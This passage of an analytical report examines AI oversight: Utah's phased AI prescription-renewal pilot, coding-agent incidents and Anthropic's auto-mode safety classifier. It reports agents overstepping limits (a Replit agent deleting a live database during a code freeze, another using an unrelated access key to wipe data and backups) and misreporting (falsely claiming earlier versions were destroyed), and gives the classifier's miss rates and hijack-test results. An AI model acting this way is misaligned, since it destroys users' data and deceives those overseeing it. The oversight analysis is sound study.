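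An average error rate doesn't show whether errors happen at the same time. After an update, every copy of an agent may make the same mistake on the same morning, whereas staff make different mistakes on different days. An organisation should therefore set a stricter target for errors that could harm many people at once, even if the agent does better than staff overall.

EASA's new concept paper accepts part of the objection. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that an AI system could qualify for a development level one step lower than usual if it demonstrably makes flying safer overall. This reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, a minimum level would remain, and an EASA board would decide each case. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is warier of concessions. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the association's view that the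 label "AI" does not make a lower level of control "possible or necessary".

The two positions are compatible if the evidence of a benefit is strong. The concept paper suggests collecting some of that evidence through "shadow operations", in which the AI runs on real data so that its developers can study how it performs. An organisation could do the same with an agent, recording what the agent would have done while staff handle the cases. The records would show how often the agent was right, but not how staff would behave once they relied on it.

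## Prescription renewals in Utah: autonomy granted in stages

Utah is going further than shadow operations. It is letting an AI system do real medical work under full supervision, then removing the supervision in stages. On 6 January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic, a health technology company, would use AI to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), no other state had approved a program that lets an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewals.

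### How a renewal works

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had in fact signed in October 2025. A request goes through these steps:

1. The patient creates an account, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a pharmacy database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over.
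3. The AI asks what the medicine is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests the patient should have had.
4. The AI compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician.

Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician if something looks wrong.

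### What the AI may not renew

The AI cannot start a new medicine or change a dose, so a clinician has always made the original decision to treat. It may renew only drugs on an approved list, which had 192 entries when the parties signed. The list covers common treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It leaves out controlled substances because Doctronic wanted drugs with little potential for abuse and an established safety record.

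The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The office does not explain each exclusion, but it probably left out antibiotics because a patient who wants a second course may have a new infection or may have been misdiagnosed the first time. Drugs that need monitoring are probably excluded because renewing them is risky if the AI cannot see the test results.

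The laboratory exclusion is less strict than it sounds. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) points out that the list includes levothyroxine, for thyroid disease, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, and that patients need blood tests to take either safely. It cites researchers who wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August that public documents do not show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. The AI can ask patients whether they have had a test, but they may not remember the result.

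### Three phases of review

Before the launch, Doctronic's main evidence was its own study of 500 urgent-care video consultations. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan in 99.2%. Since the study did not test renewals, the agreement has physicians check the AI's early work:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | If the AI approves a bad renewal |
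|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | The physician can stop it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | The physician can follow up, but the patient may already be taking the medicine |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | A reviewer will probably never see it |

A physician is therefore in the loop during Phase 1 and only audits the AI's decisions after Phase 1. The agreement sets no deadline for the Phase 2 review. Timing matters because a physician who objects after two days can still prevent most of the harm from a 90-day supply.

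The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI and how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, but it sets no threshold for any of these measures. State officials later wrote that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before it can leave Phase 1. That requirement is better than moving on automatically at patient 251, but without thresholds fixed in advance, the company and the state can decide what counts as safe after they have seen the results.

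Accounts also differ on when the phases change. The agreement counts 250 patients in total, whereas Nonalgorithmic describes a review of the first 250 requests in each group of medicines. Counting by group would be much safer, because 250 good renewals of allergy tablets are little evidence that the system can renew blood thinners safely.

### The first results

The agreement requires Doctronic to report each month how many requests its AI accepts and denies, and how often physicians agree. A single agreement rate would mix two kinds of error with very different consequences. Suppose that out of every 100 requests, the AI recommends renewal for 70 and escalates 30, and that physicians dispute five of the renewals and find ten of the escalations unnecessary. (These figures are invented.)

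| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| Escalate | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The ten unnecessary escalations are false positives, which take up a physician's time and make the patient wait. The five disputed renewals are more worrying because some could be false negatives. A physician stops these renewals in Phase 1. If the same rates held in Phase 3, every 1,000 requests would produce 50 renewals that a physician would have disputed, and the monthly sample would include only about three to five of them.

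A disagreement does not necessarily mean harm, since a physician might simply prefer a 30-day supply to a 90-day one. Doctronic rated the disagreements on a published scale of medical risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, lists the ratings as "no risk", "minor risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". By then neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. However, physicians had to authorise every renewal, so that record reflects their work as well as the AI's.

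The reviewers were also not independent. Doctronic supplied the supervising clinicians and analysed the disagreements itself. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, objected in a commentary that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, a summary from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute.

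The state has since started one. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other and that the AI is generally too cautious. Agreement between clinicians is a sensible benchmark, since no system could agree with all of them. But the rates could match even if the AI's mistakes were worse. For example, physicians might disagree with each other mostly about how long a supply to prescribe, but disagree with the AI just as often because it missed dangerous drug interactions.

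### What 600 renewals can show

Nonalgorithmic reports figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the public radio station KUER published in October. From January to September, Doctronic received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the renewals under review, both physicians disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. Doctronic says publicly that its AI agrees with physicians 97% of the time and has caused no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking its data for the state.

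Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is at most 26%. The AI may not have turned down or escalated all the rest, because a patient can give up, fail the identity check or ask for a drug that is not on the list before the AI makes any recommendation.

If 600 patients received renewals and none was seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 0.5%, or one in 200, by the rule of three. Also with no serious harm, the upper bound would be 1.2% after the 250 patients of Phase 1 and 0.24% after the 1,250 patients of Phases 1 and 2 together. At 100,000 renewals a year, a rate of 0.24% would mean 240 people seriously harmed. The pilot could therefore show that a system is very dangerous, but it is too small to show that one is safe enough for a whole state.

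These bounds are optimistic because they assume that Doctronic learns of every harm. A patient who takes the wrong dose for months may end up in a hospital whose staff have never heard of the company. The 600 renewals may also represent fewer than 600 patients, since some may have renewed more than once. And with 192 drugs, there are only about three renewals per drug, which is almost no evidence about any particular one.

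The rule of three doesn't apply to the 13 safety concerns, because it requires a record with no failures. Thirteen would be about 2% of the renewals if reviewers checked 600, and a higher share if they checked fewer.

### The licensing board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which the prescriber looks for side effects and new drug interactions, adjusts the dose and checks whether the medicine still works. Without that assessment, patients may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. The board also complained that it learned of the pilot only after it went live, even though the board's job is to protect the public and its members have decades of experience in many specialties.

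The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office gave these reasons:

- A physician approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot already met the standard of care.
- The AI had to ask about the same things the board listed, including side effects, interactions and whether the medicine still worked, and had to escalate complicated cases.
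- Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and the state had adopted many of their changes.
- The state received monthly reports and could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.
- The legislature had created the AI office in 2024 to run temporary, supervised tests of this kind and report what it learned.

The officials also invited the board to review the data and future proposals.

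This reply is a convincing argument against an immediate suspension. Stopping the pilot in Phase 1 would have protected few patients and ended the collection of evidence that both sides needed. But the reply depends on the physicians' checks, so it does not resolve the board's objection to Phases 2 and 3, when the AI would act before a physician had reviewed the renewal.

The board's account of renewals also has a weakness, which is that it describes how physicians ought to handle them. In practice, according to the AI office's memorandum, a covering clinician often works through a queue of requests with limited review of each patient's recent results. Neither side measured how often ordinary renewals go wrong, which they needed as a baseline for comparison.

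The board was right that the state should have consulted it earlier. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about particular drugs that were still on the list after the state's own experts had vetted it. Within weeks of the letter, the AI office proposed to remove one of those drugs and restrict several others.

### Must the AI see a patient's health record?

The office made those proposals in its memorandum of 6 May. The main question was whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's electronic health record from their usual clinic before renewing a prescription. Surescripts shows which medicines a pharmacy dispensed, but a full record may also show that a patient's kidneys are failing, that she is pregnant, or that a specialist stopped the drug last week.

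The office then compared the AI with the other ways people get renewals. For years, telehealth companies have renewed medicines for patients whose records they usually cannot see. In Utah, a pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's permission. Requiring full records would therefore hold the AI to a standard that several existing services do not meet.

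The office admitted that this comparison has limits. A pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may know them, and an emergency physician can examine them. A long record is also most useful in chronic disease, because the question is whether a treatment that was once right is still right.

The risks of letting an AI renew prescriptions have to be weighed against the harm from missed medicine. The office cites an estimate that links failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100–300 billion in avoidable spending. Doctronic's founders cite the same number of deaths in a blog post, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, and conclude that "the status quo is the biggest risk".

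That number is too broad to settle the matter, because people also stop taking medicines over cost, side effects or forgetfulness, which faster renewals don't address. The relevant figure is the share of Doctronic's users who would otherwise have run out. Suppose, using invented rates, that going without a medicine seriously harms 1% of patients and that using the AI instead of a physician adds a 0.1% risk of serious harm. The service then does more good than harm only if more than one user in ten would have gone without their medicine. The office acknowledges that it does not know how the people who choose the service differ from other patients.

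It considered these options:

| Option | Rule | Drawback, according to the office |
|---|---|---|
| A | The AI may renew only if Doctronic retrieves the patient's record or the patient accepts a free video appointment with one of its clinicians | Shuts out patients who have no accessible record and decline the appointment |
| B | Doctronic must recommend the record or the appointment, but patients may decline both and give a reason | Some renewals still happen without a record |
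| C | No change | Leaves the AI short of information and reveals nothing about why records are hard to obtain |

The office chose B. It judged that A would add only a little safety, because the list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most and physicians were checking every renewal in Phase 1. It also thought that renewals under B would be about as well informed as those from several existing services, and it valued the data B would produce on the AI's safety and on the obstacles to sharing records.

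The memorandum explains its reasoning unusually openly for a regulator's document, but the case against A is weaker than it looks. To show how many people A might shut out, the office cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Most of them could still have used the free appointment. Doctronic usually charges $39 for a video visit. If that is roughly what a visit costs to provide, one visit per patient would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a $1 million harm by about one in 26,000. The pilot could not detect an improvement that small, so a lack of evidence for A is not a reason to reject it. Under ALARP, Doctronic would have had to show that the burden of A was grossly disproportionate to the benefit, whereas the office asked only whether the benefit was modest.

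Nor should the physicians' checks count in favour of B, since they end with Phase 1 and B would continue without them.

### Changes for particular drugs

The office also proposed new rules for the drugs that had worried the boards' members:

| Drug | Use | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide | Irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the list, along with similar drugs |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | Preventing blood clots | Ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and surgery before each refill, and escalate after any "yes"; start with 30 days; require a physician visit at about day 90, a review twice a year and current laboratory results |
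| Prednisone, methylprednisolone | Inflammation | Never renew a short tapering course; for long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone | High blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |

These rules are the best part of the memorandum because they match the AI's freedom to the harm each drug can do and use fixed triggers that do not depend on the AI's judgement. They also undermine the argument for Option B, because if apixaban requires current laboratory results, the list had not already excluded the drugs for which records matter most.

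The rules also have gaps. The memorandum sets no rule for ticagrelor, furosemide or torsemide, all of which were on the original list. Ticagrelor also prevents clots and can cause bleeding, and furosemide and torsemide are diuretics like chlorthalidone. A hazard analysis that started from the loss, such as a serious bleed, would have identified every drug on the list that could cause it.

According to the state's slides, officials later removed one drug from the list, clarified the process for others, and strengthened the requirements on health records.

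### Who is liable for a bad renewal?

When a physician renews the wrong medicine, the patient can sue, and the licensing board can discipline the physician. The Utah agreement keeps the patient's right to sue but removes much of the discipline. The state will not penalise Doctronic for letting its AI authorise renewals within the agreed limits. It also promises not to act against a physician whose only part in a renewal is being the named prescriber. The agreement also exempts the AI service from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, which could make it harder for a patient to prove what went wrong.

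Doctronic tried to limit lawsuits in its original terms of service too. It claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A renewal costs $4, so for most patients the cap would have been $200. In May the AI office told Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and stop applying the cap to renewals, because the company was in effect exercising clinical judgement.

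By November 2026, Doctronic had accepted in its *Terms of Service* that each renewal creates a relationship between the patient and a named physician and counts as that physician's practice of medicine. Disputes still go to arbitration unless the patient opts out. The new terms make it clearer whom an injured patient can hold responsible, but the named physician may never have seen the renewal.

Doctronic says its malpractice policy covers its AI. Nobody knows how a court would rule on a claim, because the courts "have not been asked to yet", as Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

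The pilot must also comply with federal law, which a state cannot waive. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had signalled it did not plan to intervene. The agreement makes Doctronic responsible for getting any federal permission it needs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for any. The FDA's restraint allows the pilot to continue, but it does not mean the agency has found the system safe, and the agency could change its mind.

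### Has advance review ended?

Utah last confirmed in May 2026 that physicians were checking every renewal before it went out, and it has not announced an end to Phase 1. According to Doctronic's November terms, renewals go out under a physician's name "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal". This wording allows for Phases 2 and 3 but does not show that either has begun.

The number of renewals is not enough to answer the question either. If the threshold is 250 patients in total, the pilot had probably passed it by September. If it is 250 completed renewals in each group of medicines, no more than two groups could have reached it. The answer matters to patients, and the state could easily post it on its website.

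The original agreement ran for 12 months, until late October, and could be extended once, by up to a year. In November, Doctronic's terms still described the service as operating under the agreement, so the state has presumably extended it.

Meanwhile, Utah has moved on to other uses, launching further clinical pilots with outside evaluators in October (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on by then. In its slides, the state asks the medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

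Mello considers most of the drugs in Doctronic's pilot low-risk but has warned about scope creep, in which approval for one narrow use quickly leads to much broader ones. One new pilot already goes beyond renewals. Lund (2026) reports in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* that Nolla Health has permission to let AI issue first prescriptions, including for acne, also in three stages. Although a bad acne prescription may do less harm than a bad renewal of a blood thinner, a first prescription requires a diagnosis, which Doctronic's AI never has to make. Nolla will therefore need its own evidence at each stage.

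## Coding agents: deleted data and the failure of manual approval

Utah's pilot began with a physician approving every renewal. Coding agents, which write software and run commands for a developer, have long relied on a similar check, in which the user is prompted to approve or refuse an action that could cause damage before the agent takes it. Deletions of live data in 2025 and 2026 show what can happen when that check is missing or the user lets a harmful command through. A 2026 experiment measured how often people stop such commands.

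### A deletion during a code freeze

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, whose platform builds and hosts software, deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was using the agent to build an app. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change the live system. According to SaaStr, the agent kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters. The database held records of 1,206 executives and almost as many companies.

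The agent could reach this data because Replit used one database for both development and live customers, which Lemkin had not realised. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr found that the platform had no way to enforce it.

SaaStr recovered the data, but the agent nearly prevented this by falsely reporting that it had destroyed every earlier version. A user who believed the report might not have tried to recover the data.

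Within 72 hours Replit's chief executive announced separate databases for development and live use, with the agent limited to the development one by default. Replit also added a one-click restore and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The agent now reads live data through a read-only copy. Replit's *Data recovery* describes how customers can restore a live database to an earlier point, with seven days of history on one of the cheaper plans. Separating the databases is the most important of these changes because it applies least privilege and works even if the agent ignores its instructions.

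### A deletion the owner watched

The second case is harder to blame on a missing barrier, because a person was watching. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 26 February 2026 to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a record, called a state file, of the ones it manages.

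Grigorev already used Terraform to run the DataTalks.Club course platform. Claude Code advised him to keep the new site separate, but he put both in one setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent could therefore reach the course platform while working on the new site.

He had also changed computers and left the state file behind, so Terraform began to create everything again. Grigorev noticed a suspiciously long list of new resources and stopped the process. He then told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied over his old files and did not notice when the agent unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform.

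The agent then wrote that it would run Terraform's "destroy" command, because this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. That sounded logical to Grigorev, so he let it proceed. The command deleted the servers, the network, the automatic backups and the database, which held two and a half years of students' work.

AWS found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours later, so this loss was reversible too, but only by luck. He has since made several changes:

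- The agent may no longer run Terraform commands. He reviews every plan and runs destructive commands himself.
- Both Terraform and AWS now refuse to delete the database until someone turns off the protection.
- Some backups are outside Terraform's control, and an automatic job restores one every night to check that it works.
- The state file is in shared storage, so it no longer depends on one laptop.

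Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to the small setup mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev blames himself for delegating the commands and for relying on backups he had not fully tested. His experience also shows that a reviewer can miss an error that isn't visible on the screen. He stopped the first error because he could see it there. The second depended on a file that had changed without his seeing it, and the agent's explanation of its command made sense if the file was correct.

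An agent can do damage faster than a person can intervene. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes an agent that deleted his company's live database and its backups in nine seconds in April 2026. The agent was working in a test environment when it found an access key in an unrelated file. The company had created the key to manage web addresses, but the key also allowed storage to be deleted, and the hosting service did not ask for confirmation. About 30 hours later, the company was running on a three-month-old backup, and Crane did not know whether the host could recover the rest of the data.

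### Approval fatigue

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them, or 36%. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 (with some overlap), the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. People chose which incidents to report, so these figures do not show how often approval fails in ordinary use.

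*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) attributes automatic approval partly to the number of prompts, which can reach hundreds in a session. Users faced with so many requests tend to stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. The paper illustrates this with two safeguards for the same agent, one that asks the user to approve five actions and another that asks about hundreds. With the second, the user is tired and used to clicking "approve" by the 300th harmless request, so a malicious action gets through. The paper concludes that a safeguard has to use a person's attention sparingly as well as identify risky actions.

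*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings, and notes that displaying a request does not ensure that the user understands it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) says that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A tool that learned its user's preferences from past clicks could therefore learn to allow actions that the user had approved without carefully considering them.

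Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates alone do not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, which suggests that they read plans more carefully, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Researchers would need to include dangerous requests in a test to measure whether users notice them.

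### How much autonomy users give

Many users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, and on data from Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. A Claude model classified the data because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading it.

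Claude Code then asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does before it stops or the user interrupts.)

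Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. That is plausible, but users' reasons for interrupting are weak evidence that they catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the study does not report how many.

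Monitoring also gets harder as the work gets longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Among customers' own agents, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic regards these percentages as upper limits because the model that classified the calls sometimes mistakenly detected human involvement.

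Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, but these add up over a long task. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 tool calls takes eight irreversible actions on average. Most are probably harmless, but the study did not estimate how much damage the others did. It also covered only one company's models, and nearly half of the sampled calls were for software engineering.

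### Auto mode: a second model judges the action

On 24 March 2026, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) records, the company introduced a setting that replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a second model that judges each risky action before it happens. It was meant for people who would otherwise turn the prompts off. As launched, it worked like this:

1. The agent may read files and edit those in the current project without a check, because developers can usually undo such edits.
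2. Other actions, including most commands and web requests, go to the classifier. A fast first stage answers only "block" or "allow", and leans towards blocking.
3. If the first stage flags an action, the second stage reasons about it at greater length and makes the final decision.
4. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

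The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent could not use them to lead the classifier to treat a dangerous command as safe. Grigorev had no such protection when his agent gave him a persuasive reason.

The classifier also has to decide what the user authorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent prepares to delete branches from the shared server. Auto mode blocks this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

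Anthropic published these error rates at launch:

| Test | Cases | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in employees' ordinary use | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces the number of harmless actions blocked from 85 in every 1,000 to four, but it also lets through more than twice as many dangerous ones.

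The 17% figure is the most relevant to the deletions above because it comes from real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. It is also the least certain, since about nine misses in 52 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. The cases came from actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so the test leaves out any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation of auto mode, also examined ambiguous permission.

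Anthropic wrote that whether 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative. Auto mode was a large improvement for someone who had turned off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully read every request. The company had not yet measured how many people read carefully.

### The study of 1,053 testers

In a study published on 7 August, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for coding sessions in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Auto mode judged the same commands.

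The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands one caught and the other did not, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

For every 1,000 dangerous commands, people would therefore miss about 864 and auto mode about 110.

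People also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue is only part of the problem, because testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts.

The table also shows that these reviewers would have added little as a second check. If a command had to pass both auto mode and the tester, 110 would still have got through, compared with 116 for auto mode alone. Testers stopped only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, less than half their overall rate, so the two tended to miss the same commands.

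### Why the base rate matters

The study measures how many dangerous commands get through once an agent proposes them. It can't tell us how often agents propose them, because the researchers planted exactly one for each tester to see.

The next table applies the study's results to 100,000 commands with three invented base rates. It assumes that auto mode still blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as it did in March.

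| Dangerous commands | Missed by people | Missed by auto mode | Harmless commands auto mode blocks | Share of its blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 864 | 110 | 396 | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 86 | 11 | 400 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1 | 400 | 2% |

In every row, auto mode misses about an eighth as many dangerous commands as people do, but the number of additional dangerous commands it catches falls from 754 to about eight. The value of catching those eight depends on the harm they would do. If each would cost $100, using auto mode instead of the testers saves less than a cent per command reviewed, but if each would destroy a database worth $1 million, it saves about $75.

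When danger is rare, most of auto mode's blocks are mistakes, as with the generator alarms. If each block prompted the user, approval fatigue would return and users would soon learn to dismiss the prompts. Auto mode largely avoids this by sending the block to the agent first, so after most false positives the agent only has to try again.

Auto mode can also increase the number of dangerous commands, because an agent that stops less often does more. Anthropic reports that business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes. If dangerous commands rose by the same proportion, auto mode would miss 138 for every 1,000 that people would have reviewed under manual approval, still far fewer than the 864 people would have missed. Auto mode would lose this advantage only if there were nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as under manual approval.

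### How far to trust the result

Anthropic paid for the study, makes the product and benefits when customers let its agent work for longer. The testers were also working on other people's code in an unfamiliar environment. They had nothing to lose if a command deleted something and may have assumed that a paid exercise was safe. Developers protecting their own data would probably do better than 13.6%.

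However, they would have to do much better to change the conclusion. To match auto mode, they would need to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. Grigorev knew his own system and had every reason to protect it, yet he let the "destroy" command run. There is therefore strong evidence that routine prompts are a poor safeguard, but weaker evidence about how poor they are.

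Auto mode's performance on difficult cases is also less clear. The study used clearly dangerous commands, whereas the overreaching actions in the March test often looked like sensible ways to finish a task. Nobody has published a comparison of people and auto mode on such actions.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own settings, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

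Anthropic also commissioned two outside tests. Apollo Research, a UK company, found that auto mode's miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Trajectory Labs reported that none of 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models through hidden instructions succeeded with auto mode on. These attempts weren't independent, because they consisted of ten tries at each of 72 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 4% on the attack success rate, compared with 0.4% for 720 independent trials. The agents also resisted almost all of the attacks with auto mode off, so the test is weak evidence of how much the classifier added.

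Willison says Anthropic staff told him that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. That shows confidence in the product but does not measure its errors.

On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. Enterprise customers and those using its models through cloud providers still had to choose it, which Anthropic said would give their administrators time to review the change. By November, according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Organisations with settings for US health-privacy law still start with manual approval.

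### When a person's approval still helps

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though people in the study missed 86% of dangerous commands. The advice is reasonable because a developer who sets aside ten minutes to check one change to a live database is in a different situation from a tester clicking through the 60th prompt of the day. However, the study did not test this kind of review, so it does not show how well it works.

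The reviewer also needs the right information. Anthropic now lists Terraform's "destroy" command among the actions that auto mode blocks by default. With that block in place, the agent might have asked Grigorev for permission, and he would probably have given it, because he believed the command would remove only duplicates. A prompt that listed the course database among the items to delete would have been much more useful. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action.

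Limits that don't depend on anyone's attention are better still. Deletion protection would have stopped the "destroy" command no matter who approved it, and tested backups reduce the harm from mistakes that no reviewer catches. Instructions like Lemkin's can also be lost if they are given only in conversation. Auto mode treats a statement such as "don't push" as a reason to block that action, but Anthropic warns that it may lose the statement when it shortens a long conversation. Users who need a guarantee have to write a fixed rule.

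These results may not carry over to other kinds of work. Software developers see far more requests than most reviewers, and they can often test or undo what an agent has done. A physician in the first phase of Utah's pilot reviews one patient's renewal at a time, is trained to judge it and is professionally responsible for the outcome, so should catch more than 14% of dangerous cases. But a long queue of nearly identical, mostly correct renewals could cause the same fatigue, and a high rate of agreement with the AI would not reveal it.

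Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this slows the work without necessarily making it safer. The company has a commercial interest in that view, but its evidence supports the argument for routine commands. The evidence does not support dropping approval for rare, irreversible actions, where a mistake can do far more harm than a delay. An organisation that relies on approval can test it as the study did, by occasionally placing harmless imitations of dangerous requests among the real ones and counting how many its reviewers refuse.

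## Experiments that measure what safer behaviour costs

Anthropic's tests of auto mode counted both the dangerous commands that the classifier allowed and the harmless ones it blocked. Other researchers have run two-sided tests on the agents themselves, measuring how much useful work an agent gives up when it behaves more safely. In some of these tests, the agent gave up almost none.

### A cap on harm

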